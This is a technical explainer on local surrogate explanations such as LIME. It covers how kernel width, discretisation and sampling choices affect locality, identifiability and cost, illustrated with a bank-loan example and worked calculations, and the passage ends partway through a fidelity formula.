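# Locality, identifiability and computational cost in local surrogate explanations

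## What a local surrogate explanation is, and three difficulties in making one

A local surrogate explanation explains one prediction of a complex machine-learning model. To produce it, an analyst feeds the model many variations of the original input, records the outputs, and fits a much simpler model to them, usually a linear formula with a few terms or a small decision tree. This simple model, the surrogate, has to imitate the complex one only near the original input, and people read its terms or branches as the explanation. The best-known method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). In *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of its variants, Knab, Marton and colleagues counted more than 21,000 papers that cite LIME.

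Suppose a bank refuses someone a loan. The bank's scoring model, say a forest of a thousand decision trees, used about twenty entries from the application (such as income, age, years in the current job and missed payments) to calculate a probability of default, which was above the bank's cut-off. If the applicant asks why, the complete answer is the thousand trees, which nobody can read. The bank may not even have the trees. If it rents the model from a vendor, it can only submit applications and receive scores. A model that people can use only in this way is called a black box. Knab and colleagues list loan approvals, medical diagnoses and legal judgments among the uses where people increasingly demand explanations.

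Replacing the forest with a simple formula tends to fail, because a formula short enough to read is too crude to match the forest's scores for students, pensioners and company directors all at once. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, describe this as a conflict between complexity and fidelity (how well the surrogate matches the model), which eases if the surrogate only has to be right in a small region. For applicants much like this one, a short formula has a chance. But a smaller region reduces what they call coverage, the range of applicants for whom the formula holds. A formula that holds only for this applicant and a few near-copies may be very accurate and still give the bank almost no information.

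Such formulas can reveal a lot when they work. Ribeiro and colleagues had a text classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94% right on held-out posts. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave high weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. The classifier's accuracy was 57.3% on a new set of web pages about the two subjects.

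### The objective

Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation of a prediction as the solution of a minimisation problem:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

The symbols mean the following.

- f is the black-box model. For a classifier, f(x) is the probability of one class, and an analyst who cares about several classes needs a separate explanation for each.
- x is the input to explain (the refused application), and z stands for any sampled variation of it.
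- G is a family of models that a person can read, such as linear models or shallow trees, and g is one member of it.
- πₓ(z) is a proximity measure. It is large when z is close to x and small when z is far away, so it defines the neighbourhood.
- L(f, g, πₓ) measures how badly g imitates f, with errors close to x counting most. When L is low, g has high local fidelity.
- Ω(g) measures the complexity of g, for instance the depth of a tree or the number of non-zero weights in a linear model.
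- ξ(x) is the g that achieves the minimum, and this is the explanation.

That is a template, and several methods fit it. In the version that Ribeiro and colleagues ran, g is linear and L is a weighted sum of squared errors over the samples:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², with πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / ν²)

Here z′ is the sample z expressed in the features the explanation uses, D is a distance (they suggest cosine distance for text and Euclidean distance for images), and ν is the kernel width, which they write as σ. A sample's weight falls to almost zero a short distance from x when ν is small, but distant samples still count when ν is large.

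Their Ω equals zero if g uses at most K features and infinity if it uses more. As Christoph Molnar notes in his textbook chapter *LIME*, the software doesn't balance accuracy against simplicity, although the formula appears to. The user fixes K beforehand and the program minimises the loss.

### The procedure

The analyst **chooses the representation**, that is, the features the explanation will use, which need not be the model's inputs. A text classifier may work on long vectors of numbers that a reader can't interpret, while its explanation uses the presence or absence of words. For images, Ribeiro and colleagues use superpixels, which are contiguous patches of similar pixels. For the loan, the analyst might choose "age 30 to 40" or "two or more missed payments". A string of ones and zeros then describes each sample, with a one for each feature of x that the sample keeps and a zero for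 each that it doesn't. The choice of features limits what the explanation can express. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues note that the presence or absence of superpixels can't explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro".

**Draw samples.** For text and images, LIME randomly picks how many features of x to keep, and then which ones. It converts each resulting string of ones and zeros back into an input that f can process by deleting words from the text or painting patches of the image grey. For a table, LIME draws new values for each column from a normal distribution with that column's mean and standard deviation.

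**Query f.** The analyst runs each sample through the black box and stores the output as its label. Labeling n samples takes n queries. The analyst never uses data on whether past borrowers repaid. The surrogate is a model of the bank's model, so even a perfect surrogate will repeat any mistakes the bank's model makes about people.

**Weight by distance.** Each sample gets the weight πₓ(z).

LIME selects K features with the Lasso, a form of linear regression whose penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero. LIME loosens the penalty until K features have non-zero weights, then refits those features' weights by least squares.

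The surrogate's coefficients are easy to read when the features are yes-or-no. A weight of 0.12 on "two or more missed payments" means that, for cases close to this applicant, the surrogate's predicted probability of default is 0.12 higher when that feature is present.

In an example from Molnar, a decision tree classifies the YouTube comment "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)" as spam with probability 0.99. He prints five shortened versions of the comment. The probability is still 0.99 for the two that keep "channel!" but falls to 0.17 for the three that lack it. Molnar weights each version by the share of words it keeps, so a version missing one of the seven words has a weight of 0.86. The fitted surrogate gives "channel!" a large positive weight and gives zero to "visit" and the smiley, which seems right. However, an analyst could not work out what "visit" or the smiley contributes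 from the five printed versions alone, because all five contain both.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME recovers the features that matter on models simple enough to check, sparse logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words for any product review. LIME's explanations found over 90% of those words. This is close to the best case for the method, since the models were already simple and LIME had 15,000 samples per explanation. They also warn that if f is strongly non-linear even within the neighbourhood, there may be no faithful linear g. They suggest measuring the fit on the samples and showing the result to the user.

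### The three difficulties

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, named three known challenges for explanations derived around single examples: the definition of locality, "e.g., for structured data"; identifiability; and computational cost, because some of the methods require "a full-fledged optimization subroutine". They list these in one sentence of their introduction and do not argue for them there, but they cite one earlier work each for identifiability and the subroutine.

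#### Locality

Everything in the LIME objective depends on πₓ, but the objective doesn't specify how to choose it. Poyiadzi and colleagues show that this choice can reverse the sign of a coefficient. They trained a neural network on a toy problem with two features, picked one input, and fitted logistic regressions to samples from circles of different sizes around it. The first feature's coefficient was positive in the largest circle and negative in the smaller ones. In the loan example, two analysts could both follow the LIME procedure, yet one could tell the applicant that a longer time in the job had counted against her and the other that it had counted in her favor.

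"Structured data" has two meanings that nearly contradict each other. Data engineers call a table structured because every row has the same columns, and they call text unstructured. Researchers on structured prediction use the word for objects whose parts are related to one another, such as sentences, time series, graphs and molecules. A loan application is structured in the engineers' sense but barely so in the researchers', so "tabular data" is a less confusing name for it.

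Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola almost certainly meant objects with related parts. A year earlier, in *A causal framework for explaining the predictions of black-box sequence-to-sequence models* (2017), they had tried to explain machine translations, where the input and the output are both sentences. They noted that LIME assumes an input with a fixed-size numerical representation, and they called making variations "a major challenge with any structured inputs". If an analyst changes the income on a loan application, the result is still a loan application, though perhaps an odd one. But deleting a word from a sentence may leave something that no one would write, and deleting an atom from a molecule may leave something that is not a molecule. It is also unclear how far apart two sentences are. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola dealt with this by training a second neural network to generate sentences similar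 in meaning to the original, so their neighbourhood was whatever that network produced.

#### Identifiability

An explanation is identifiable if the available inputs and outputs determine it uniquely. Suppose that income and credit limit are either both high or both low in every sampled application. Then a surrogate that puts all its weight on income can match f as well as one that puts it all on credit limit, so the data can't determine which to choose.

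On this point, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola cite *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* by Li, Liu and colleagues (2017), which is a strange choice. Li and colleagues built an image classifier that compares each input with a small set of learned typical examples. On handwritten digits it reached 99.22% accuracy, against 99.23% for an ordinary network of similar complexity. Those experiments have no bearing on whether explanations are unique. The relevant passage is a remark in the introduction that, with explanations made after training, it may be easy to create "multiple conflicting yet convincing explanations" of one classification, none of them the correct reason. The worry is sensible, but Li and colleagues offer it as a motive for building a different sort of network and neither prove nor test it. The textbook theory of when a regression has a unique solution would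 have been a stronger reference.

Li and colleagues make a second remark, about visualising networks, that also applies to LIME. Some visualisation methods produce unreadable images unless the researcher adds a regulariser, a penalty that favours natural-looking results. Li and colleagues object that the image then mixes what the network computes with the effect of the regulariser. The penalty Ω and the Lasso step have the same effect on a surrogate. When the samples don't settle whether the explanation should use income or credit limit, the fitting procedure still returns an answer, and the applicant can't tell that the penalty on longer formulas decided it.

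#### Computational cost

For the optimisation subroutine, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola cite *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015). To find what a single unit in an image network responds to, Yosinski and colleagues start from an image and repeatedly adjust its pixels to raise the unit's activation, while blurring, shrinking or clipping the picture to keep it recognisable. They tried 300 random combinations of settings and kept four. This is an optimisation, but it shows what a unit responds to and does not explain a prediction. It uses no surrogate, and it would not run on a black box because it relies on gradients. The citation makes more sense if the sentence is about explanations of trained networks in general, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola do mention gradient-based methods just before it.

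Better evidence about surrogates comes later in their own paper. They searched for the nearby input whose explanation differed most from that of a given input. Each step of the search meant running LIME again from the start, with new samples and a new fit. They allowed LIME 40 evaluations per search and the other post-hoc explanation methods 200, citing LIME's computing time.

### Instability, and how the difficulties interact

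After naming the three challenges, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola add their own criticism, that explanations made one point at a time can contradict each other for nearly identical inputs. Their workshop paper *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) shows this with LIME and SHAP, a related method that divides a prediction among the features by a rule from game theory. Both methods gave stable explanations for a linear classifier, but their explanations for a small neural network on the same kind of two-dimensional data varied significantly within small neighbourhoods. In the longer paper, they added faint noise to an image of a digit, and the explanations changed visibly even though the predicted probability changed by no more than 0.0001.

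These complaints have persisted. The survey by Knab and colleagues sorts the known problems of LIME under locality, fidelity, interpretability, stability and efficiency. Identifiability has no heading of its own, but the survey covers part of it under stability, where its symptoms appear. Knab and colleagues also warn against treating the problems as independent, since improving locality can reduce efficiency.

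A linear surrogate imitates f better in a narrower neighbourhood, but narrowing the neighbourhood also takes weight away from most of the samples, and the ones that still count are all very similar to x. This leaves less information to determine the coefficients. The bank's analyst can restore it by drawing more samples close to the applicant, each of which requires one more query. But if the sampler always changes income and credit limit together, even a million samples won't show how to divide the weight between those two features.

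## Setting the neighbourhood for tabular data

To explain one row of a table, an analyst has to decide whether to cut the numeric columns into ranges, how to draw the samples, how to measure their distance from x, and how quickly a sample's weight should fall with that distance. LIME's Python library has a default for all four, so the bank's analyst can get an explanation without thinking about any of them. Together, these harmless-looking defaults make the explanation a good deal less local than most users probably assume.

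### Cutting columns into ranges

According to its documentation, LIME discretises numeric columns by default, splitting each at its quartiles into four bins that each hold a quarter of the training data. If the applicant is 34, her age might become "between 29 and 38", and the surrogate's only input for a sample's age is 1 if it falls in that bin and 0 otherwise. LIME's page on its discretisers says that this applies to every column the user hasn't declared categorical. An analyst who forgets to declare a column of branch codes may end up telling the applicant that "branch between 101 and 200" raised her risk.

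Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) point out in *bLIMEy* that binning implicitly sets a neighbourhood before any weighting by distance. In their example, the first column has the bins "below 2", "2 to 7" and "above 7", and the second has "below 0" and "0 or more". For the input (4, 2), LIME keeps only the bins "2 to 7" and "0 or more". Each coefficient therefore compares being inside the input's bin for that column with being anywhere outside it.

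This is local in a rather weak sense. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, worked out what the coefficients of the default implementation converge to as the number of samples grows. When the kernel is wide, all samples count about equally, and their formula reduces to

βⱼ ≈ E[f(z) | zⱼ in x's bin] − E[f(z) | zⱼ in any other bin]

where βⱼ is the coefficient of column j and E is an average over the samples. For the applicant's age, this is the average score of all sampled people aged 29 to 38, whatever their income, job or payment record, minus the average score of everyone else. So the bin restricts age, but the other columns vary over the whole dataset. With twenty columns of four bins each, a typical sample shares five of x's bins. The chance that it shares all twenty is about one in a trillion, and LIME draws 5,000 samples.

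If f is a sum of separate functions of the columns, the formula is exact at every kernel width, by Garreau and von Luxburg's expression for such models. Take f(z) = z₁² with standard normal data, and an input with x₁ = 2, which is in the top quartile (above 0.67). If the samples in each bin follow the data, the average of z₁² is 1.86 in the top quartile and 0.71 elsewhere, so the coefficient is about 1.14 for every ν. It would be the same for x₁ = 0.7 or x₁ = 3, and by symmetry also for x₁ = −2, where the model's slope is −4 instead of 4. The coefficient is therefore not a rate of change.

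All inputs that share every bin get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise. Garreau and von Luxburg confirmed this on a model of wine data, where explanations for other points in the same box were indistinguishable from the original. f usually varies within a box, so the surrogate can't match it at every point. But a small raise that moves the applicant's income over a quartile boundary can change the explanation completely. Garreau and von Luxburg suggest that these boundaries may account for some of the instability that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola observed.

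For a linear model, each surrogate coefficient is proportional to the model's own coefficient, so a column that the model ignores gets zero. But the factor of proportionality is the column's mean inside x's bin minus the average of its means in the other bins, and this can also be zero. Garreau and von Luxburg drew ten columns uniformly between −10 and 10 and explained a linear model at an input near the centre. With four bins, the coefficients were clearly different from zero. With five, x fell in the middle bin of every column, where the mean is close to the average of the means in the other bins, and all ten coefficients dropped to nearly zero. A reader of the second explanation would have concluded that the model used none of the columns, although it depended on all ten.

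The theorem behind these results guarantees convergence only when the number of samples is very large. For ten columns and four bins, the constants in its bound already require more than 10¹⁶ samples. However, in simulations with 5,000 samples and 100 repetitions, the predicted coefficients closely matched the observed ones, so the formulas seem to be a good guide in practice.

Switching discretisation off lets the surrogate represent slopes. Kopper's *LIME and Neighborhood*, a chapter of an LMU Munich text on interpretable machine learning, strongly recommends doing so, and suggests that LIME could keep the explanation readable by printing each coefficient multiplied by the feature's value. But Sokol and colleagues warn that switching discretisation off also removes the implicit neighbourhood that the bins provided, so locality then depends entirely on the sampler and the kernel. An analyst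 who wants to say how the score would respond to a little more income should probably turn the bins off and choose the sampler and kernel carefully. The bins are adequate for comparing the average score of people in this income range with everyone else's, though most applicants who ask why they received their score aren't asking for that comparison.

### The sampling distribution

With bins on, LIME picks one of the four bins at random for each column. It then draws a value from a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of that bin's training data, cut off at the bin's edges. With bins off, it uses the single normal distribution described earlier for the whole column. For a categorical column, it draws each category in proportion to how often it occurs in the training data.

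In all three cases LIME draws each column independently. Garreau and von Luxburg point out that two columns may be highly correlated in the training data, and the samples will not preserve that correlation. The bank's black box will therefore score 22-year-olds with thirty years in their current job, and the surrogate will fit those scores along with the rest. Garreau and von Luxburg also doubt that a normal distribution suits financial data, where extreme values are more common than under a normal distribution.

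As Molnar notes in *LIME*, the library takes its samples from the centre of mass of the training data, not from around x. He calls this problematic but sees a reason for it. If the model's output hardly changes close to x, samples from there would give the surrogate nothing to learn, whereas samples from the whole dataset are likely to include some with different predictions. Sampling around x is also possible, but it requires deciding how far from x to go.

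Binning adds its own noise. LIME samples the bins first and then has to generate a number for each one, because "income in the third quartile" doesn't specify an income. Two samples with the same string of ones and zeros can therefore get different scores from f. Sokol and colleagues attribute part of LIME's randomness to this step. For a table, unlike an image or a text, the analyst can avoid this step by drawing actual values first and then assigning them to bins. Sokol and colleagues add that this order requires a sampler that stays close to x, since the bins no longer determine where the samples fall.

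### Distance, and mixed columns

With bins on, the squared distance between a sample and x is the number of columns in which their bins differ. An applicant who earns one pound more than the upper edge of x's income bin is as far away, in that column, as a millionaire. With bins off, the library divides each column by its standard deviation and then computes the Euclidean distance. Without this scaling, income in pounds would outweigh age in years. But scaling only makes the units comparable, and Molnar asks whether a unit of distance in one feature is the same as a unit in another. The bank cannot determine from the data whether one standard deviation of age makes two applicants as different as one standard deviation of income.

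Most real tables also contain categories, such as the purpose of the loan. LIME turns these into features that equal one if the sample has the same category as x and zero if it doesn't, so that a mismatch adds one to the squared distance, as much as a difference of one standard deviation in a numeric column. This is a strong assumption that few users will ever have examined. Kopper gives an alternative due to Huang, which adds up two distances:

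d(x, z) = d_Euclidean(x, z) + λ · d_Hamming(x, z)

The first term covers the numeric columns, the second counts the mismatched categories, and λ weights each mismatch. Huang recommends setting λ to the average standard deviation of the numeric columns, which is 1 after scaling.

Suppose that sample A differs from the applicant only in income, by two standard deviations, and sample B has the same income but a different loan purpose, region and type of housing. Under LIME's distance, A is √4 = 2 from the applicant and B is √3 ≈ 1.73, so B gets more weight. Under Huang's distance, A is at 2 and B is at 3, so A gets more weight. Both distances are reasonable, but they rank the samples in opposite orders.

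A third option is Gower's distance, which also combines numeric and categorical differences and is the default in LIME's R version. Kopper advises against using it there because the package's July 2019 version applied no kernel with Gower's distance, so changing the kernel width had no effect. In a simulation with known local coefficients, the explanations that used Gower's distance did not recover those coefficients and resembled a fit to the whole dataset.

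### The default kernel width

The library's source file, *lime tabular*, gives the default width as the square root of the number of columns times 0.75, or

ν = 0.75√d

and Molnar reports the same after reading the code. It's worth checking, because Garreau and von Luxburg print the default as √(0.75d), which for ten columns is 2.74 instead of 2.37. The implementation also takes the square root of the kernel in Ribeiro and colleagues' paper, so that a sample at distance D gets the weight exp(−D²/2ν²) and not exp(−D²/ν²). The widths below all refer to the implemented version.

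Molnar asks where the 0.75 comes from, and there seems to be no good answer. When the features are binned, this value makes the kernel almost irrelevant. A sample that differs from x in all d columns has a squared distance of d, so its weight is exp(−d / 1.125d) = exp(−0.89) ≈ 0.41, however many columns there are. A sample that falls in the same bin as x in every column has a weight of 1, but samples this close to x hardly ever occur.

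### Why weighting doesn't centre the fit on x

With bins off, samples near the centre of the data can have more total weight than those near an unusual x. The kernel gives the highest weight to the samples closest to x, but there are many more samples near the centre.

One column is enough to see how this works. Suppose that the samples come from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The weighted samples then have a density proportional to the product of the sampling density and the kernel:

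exp(−(z − μ)² / 2σ²) · exp(−(z − x)² / 2ν²)

Adding the exponents gives a quadratic in z, so the result is another normal distribution. The coefficient of z² in the exponent is −½(1/σ² + 1/ν²), which gives the variance, and the coefficient of z is μ/σ² + x/ν². Multiplying the second by the variance gives the mean:

- weighted mean = (ν²μ + σ²x) / (ν² + σ²)
- weighted variance = ν²σ² / (ν² + σ²)

The centre of the fit thus lies between the centre of the data and the input x. When ν equals σ, it is halfway. To bring it nine tenths of the way to x, the analyst has to reduce ν to a third of σ. If the columns are independent, the kernel splits into one factor per column and the same calculation holds for each.

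How much this matters depends on the model. Suppose there are ten standard normal columns, with f(z) = z₁² as before and x = (2, 0, ..., 0). The true slope at x in the first column is 4. Assume no bins, no penalty on the coefficients and plenty of samples. For a normal distribution with mean m and variance s², the covariance of z² and z is 2ms², so the least-squares slope is 2m. The weighted samples in the first column have mean m = 2/(1 + ν²), so the fitted slope is 4/(1 + ν²).

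| Kernel width ν | Centre of the fit in column 1 | Standard deviation of the weighted samples | Fitted slope | Surrogate's output at x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.37 (default) | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 1.97 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 2.0 | 3.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.60 | 0.45 | 3.2 | 4.04 |
| Correct value | 2 | – | 4 | 4 |

At the default width, the fitted slope is less than a sixth of the true one. It is the correct slope for an input at 0.30, so the analyst has in effect explained the wrong applicant. The last column shows a warning sign that takes only one query to check, which is that the surrogate outputs 1.97 at x while the model outputs 4.

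Columns that the model never uses make the fitted slope less accurate, because the default width grows with d. If the table had twenty columns instead of ten, the fitted slope would be 0.33, and with a hundred it would be 0.07, even though the model, the input and the true slope would be the same.

Narrowing the kernel is not enough if the library's other defaults stay the same. Garreau and von Luxburg note that the library fits the surrogate by ridge regression, which adds a penalty to the loss equal to a constant times the sum of the squared coefficients. The constant is 1 by default. This penalty is negligible at the default width, where the weights of the 5,000 samples add up to about 1,600. At ν = 0.5, the average weight in the example is about 0.00006, so the total is only about 0.3, most of it from a handful of samples, and the penalty dominates. By a rough calculation from the average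 weights, the fitted slope would be about 0.2 instead of 3.2, which is worse than at the default width. The same calculation suggests that no kernel width gives a slope much above 2 with the default sample size and penalty. An analyst who narrows the kernel should therefore also lower the penalty or draw many more samples.

### How the width can hide a feature

If f is linear, its slope is the same everywhere, and a shifted centre does no harm to a surrogate without bins. With bins it can. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, their earlier paper on LIME, assumed normally distributed samples, bins at the quantiles of that distribution, no penalty, and weights based on the true Euclidean distance. (The last assumption differs from the library, which counts mismatched bins.) They proved that for a linear f the coefficients approach values proportional to the partial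 derivatives of f. Their formula is

βⱼ = −aⱼθⱼ / (αⱼ(1 − αⱼ))

where aⱼ is the partial derivative, αⱼ is the share of the weighted distribution that lies inside x's bin, and θⱼ compares the height of that distribution at the bin's two edges. It looks opaque, but it equals aⱼ times the weighted mean of column j inside x's bin minus the weighted mean outside it.

If the shifted centre is at the midpoint of x's bin, the two means are equal and the coefficient is zero, whatever the size of aⱼ. Suppose a column is standard normal and x's value in it is 0.43. Its bin runs from 0 to 0.67, so the midpoint is about 0.34. The weighted centre is 0.43/(1 + ν²), which equals the midpoint when ν is about 0.53.

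Garreau and von Luxburg tested LIME on f(x) = 10x₁ − 10x₂ with ten features and 10,000 samples. At ν = 1, LIME correctly gave weight only to the first two features, but their coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1, even though the model is equally sensitive to both. At ν = 0.53, only the second coefficient disappeared. For the bank, the explanation would name missed payments and omit income, even though the model relies on both equally. The omission would come from a setting that neither the applicant nor the analyst would think to question. Garreau and von Luxburg also showed that the surrogate's output at x is generally wrong even when f is linear, and that taking more samples does not correct this.

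This particular failure can't occur in the library's own scheme. Garreau and von Luxburg's later paper showed that when LIME counts mismatched bins, the kernel width ν doesn't affect the coefficients for a linear model, and only the choice of bins can make them vanish. The width does matter for non-linear models. On the wine data, one feature's coefficient changed sign as ν increased. Garreau and von Luxburg therefore recommend a large width, where the coefficients stabilise, and they consider the default satisfactory. This is sound advice for someone who wants an explanation that doesn't depend on ν. However, the coefficients stabilise because all the samples have nearly equal weights, so the weights barely define a neighbourhood.

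### What experiments show about wide and narrow kernels

A wide kernel does the most harm when the model follows different rules in different regions. Amoukou and Brunel (2026) tested this in *Regional Explanations* on a model with six independent features, each uniform between −1 and 1. The model returns X₁ + X₂ if X₆ is zero or negative, and X₃ + X₄ if X₆ is positive, so only two of the first four features affect the sum for each input. Amoukou and Brunel checked whether each explanation ranked those two highest, leaving X₆ out of the ranking.

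LIME found 53% of the features that mattered locally, while LOCO, a global method, found 50%. LOCO measures how much worse predictions become without a feature and gives the same answer for every input, so LIME's local approach gained almost nothing. This is unsurprising given the default settings. With six columns and quartile bins, samples on x's side of the switch at X₆ = 0 carry about 52% of the weight and samples on the other side carry 48%, so the surrogate fits a nearly even mixture of the two rules.

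Amoukou and Brunel's own method, R-LOCO, scored 97%. It groups inputs for which the same features matter and computes LOCO within each group. The comparison favours R-LOCO, since the test model consists of the kind of regions it is designed to find. On a harder model with interactions between features, its score fell to 67%, against 44% for LIME. The scoring also ignored signs, so it gives little evidence of whether LIME would have correctly told the applicant that something counted for or against her. But LIME's failure on the simpler model is hard to dismiss, because the features were independent and the rules were about as simple as possible.

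Kopper's experiments with the R package, run without bins, also cover the other end of the scale. In the simplest, a random forest learned a wave-shaped relationship between one feature and the outcome (a second feature was pure noise). Near the chosen input, a straight line with a slope of −4.5 described the forest well. LIME recovered this line at a kernel width of 0.08. At a width of 2, the average slope was 0.64, so the explanation had the wrong sign. Widths of 0.5 and above gave what looked like a single line through the whole wave.

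In a model with three features, one feature had a slope of 5 up to a certain value and no effect beyond it. LIME recovered the correct local slope for widths between about 0.1 and 0.7. At larger widths, the estimate drifted towards the average over both parts. Below 0.1, the coefficients varied greatly over 100 repetitions. The library's default for three columns would be 1.30, well above this range. The range of good widths shrank when Kopper made the model more complicated. For a model that was linear throughout, any width worked unless it was very small.

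Kopper therefore recommends using the smallest width at which the coefficients are stable over repeated runs. This seems better than accepting the default or choosing the width with the best fit, which would favour tiny neighbourhoods. Molnar's vaguer advice is to try several widths and see whether the explanations make sense. The obvious risk is that the bank's analyst could keep trying widths until one produces the explanation the bank wants.

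On real data there was often no suitable width for the rule to select. Kopper explained a random forest that predicts daily bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., limiting each explanation to three features and recording how often each feature appeared at widths from almost 0 to 20. For one day, temperature, wind speed and the weather situation were the main features between widths of 0.5 and 1, which looks like a stable local explanation. Several other days had no such interval. The selected features varied erratically at small widths, and once they stabilised they were already those of the global explanation. Kopper attributes much of this to sampling from the whole dataset and proposes sampling near x instead.

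## Drawing samples near the input, near the decision boundary or from real data

Several methods do what Kopper suggests and draw their samples around x. Others draw them around the nearest point where the model's decision changes, or use records the bank already holds. These approaches describe different aspects of f, so their results can differ without any of them being wrong, though papers tend to present each as the cure for LIME's lack of locality. Samples near the applicant show how her score responds to small changes in her application. Samples near the boundary show what separates refusals from approvals where she comes closest to an approval. Real applications show how the score varies among the people who apply.

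### Near the input

LIME makes its samples local by weighting them after it has drawn them. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, showed that the weights are unnecessary. If P is the sampling distribution and π the kernel, the analyst can draw directly from

P̃(z) = π(z)P(z) / ∫ π(t)P(t) dt

and count every sample equally. With the penalty rescaled to match, the surrogate converges to the same coefficients as before. It gets there with far fewer samples, which is how GLIME removes much of LIME's instability.

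This step alone doesn't make the fit any more local, however. For a table without bins, the centre of the fit is still shifted away from x, so the analyst would only reach the wrong applicant sooner. What makes the difference is dropping P altogether and drawing

z = x + ε, with ε ~ N(0, s²I)

so that x is the centre whatever the data look like. Tan and colleagues call this version GLIME-Gauss. The sampler's standard deviation s now does the job of the kernel width.

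*S-LIME* (Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues, 2022) uses the same sampler for tabular data. (The S stands for "smoothed". An unrelated method, also called S-LIME, estimates how many samples an explanation needs.) LEMON, a method from 2023, picks a direction and a distance separately. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025), which builds on LEMON, describes the steps. The sampler draws d normal numbers and divides them by the length of the vector they form, which gives a random direction. It then draws a distance r with density proportional to K(r)·r^(d−1), where K is the kernel, and moves that far from x in that direction. The factor r^(d−1) is needed because shells farther from x have more volume. A maximum distance keeps every sample inside a ball around x.

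For samples from N(x, s²), a result known as Stein's lemma gives the fitted slope exactly. If f is smooth, the least-squares slope is the average of f's own slope over the samples:

Cov(f(z), z) / s² = E[f′(z)]

In the earlier example with f(z) = z₁² and x₁ = 2, LIME's default width gave a slope of 0.60 instead of 4. When the samples are centred on x, the slope of f is 2z₁, which averages 4, so the surrogate is exact for any s. The errors on the two sides of x cancel here because the slope of z₁² is itself a straight line. For f(z) = z₁³, the slope is 3z₁², which averages 3 · 2² + 3s², so the surrogate gives 12.03 at s = 0.1, 12.75 at s = 0.5 and 15 at s = 1, compared with a true value of 12. Sampling around x removes the shifted centre, but the analyst still has to choose a width.

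The surrogate can also have the right slope but the wrong output. For z₁², its output at x is the average of f over the samples, 4 + s², so at s = 1 it outputs 5 where the model outputs 4. Comparing the two outputs at x revealed the shifted centre earlier, but here the same check would wrongly indicate a problem if the analyst only wants the slope.

Gaudel and colleagues prove that, as s shrinks, the coefficients approach the gradient of f at x, if it exists. LIME's coefficients instead go to zero when the kernel becomes very narrow, as Gaudel and colleagues saw for a random forest on wine data. They also explained a logistic regression trained on the Compas data about criminal defendants, with each method at its best width. Their surrogates identified all the features that the model relied on, while LIME's identified 52%. They also compared R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs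 that the surrogate reproduces, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than a constant. Their surrogates scored 1.00 and LIME's scored 0.42. The share of features is the more convincing result, because each R² was computed on that method's own samples.

The gradient won't help the bank because its model is a forest, whose output is constant between thresholds. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, and a surrogate fitted to samples from a narrow enough region will give every feature zero weight. Gaudel and colleagues admit this and recommend a larger width or a rule-based surrogate. On decision trees, their method did about as well as LIME.

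A larger width brings back the problem of choosing it. Suppose the predicted probability of default drops by 0.2 when income passes a threshold one standard deviation above the applicant's. Samples from N(x, s²) then give a slope of

−0.2 · φ(1/s) / s

where φ is the standard normal density. This is −0.001 at s = 0.3, −0.022 at s = 0.5, −0.048 at s = 1 and −0.025 at s = 3. The coefficient is largest when the width equals the distance to the threshold. There is no "true" slope at x to compare these numbers with, except zero. If the analyst sets s to 0.3, she will probably tell the applicant that income had no effect.

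With many columns, most samples also land much farther than s from the input x. A typical sample from N(x, s²I) in d columns lies about s√d from x, so with s = 0.5 and twenty columns the samples are about 2.2 away, and practically none is within 0.5. Sampling evenly from a ball doesn't avoid this, since half the volume of a twenty-dimensional ball is in the outer 3.4% of its radius. This probably explains why Tan and colleagues' surrogates matched an image classifier best at radii larger than s. They also found that normal, uniform and Laplace samplers with the same standard deviation did best at different radii. They advise deciding on the radius first and then picking the sampler that does best there, which seems right.

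Local samplers also need columns whose values can change by small amounts, which rules out categorical columns such as the purpose of a loan. Gaudel and colleagues note that their method requires a model that accepts continuous inputs, and that they cannot define it for text.

### Near the decision boundary

Most people the bank refuses will care more about the cut-off than about slopes. Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, argue that a surrogate for a classifier is meant to approximate the boundary between the classes, so it needs samples from both sides. If the applicant is far from the cut-off, samples drawn around her could all be refusals.

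They illustrate the problem with a random forest trained on 1,000 points that form two interlocking crescents. The forest's boundary winds between the crescents. LIME's linear boundaries for three widely separated points had similar slopes, close to that of a single line through the whole dataset, even where the forest's boundary ran in another direction.

Their own method has three steps:

1. Draw points in a small sphere around x and query the model on them. Enlarge the sphere until the model assigns some point to the other class, and keep the closest such point, x_border. The search algorithm, Growing Spheres, comes from an earlier paper of theirs.
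2. Draw N points uniformly from a sphere around x_border. In the experiments its radius was 0.3.
3. Query the model on these points and fit the surrogate to the classes it returns, without distance weights.

The column that matters most can differ between the input and the decision boundary. Let f(z) = z₁² + 3z₂ be the score of an application with two columns, let the model refuse any application that scores above −3.5, and let x = (2, 0). The slopes of f at x are 4 and 3, so a small change in the first column matters more. At the closest point on the boundary, (1, −1.5), the slopes are 2 and 3, so the second column matters more. Someone who wants to know what a slightly different application would have scored needs the slopes at x, but someone who wants to know what decides between refusal and approval probably needs the slopes at the boundary.

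To compare methods, Laugel and colleagues define a local fidelity score:

LocalFid(x, g) = Acc over z in Vₓ of ( f(z), g(z) )

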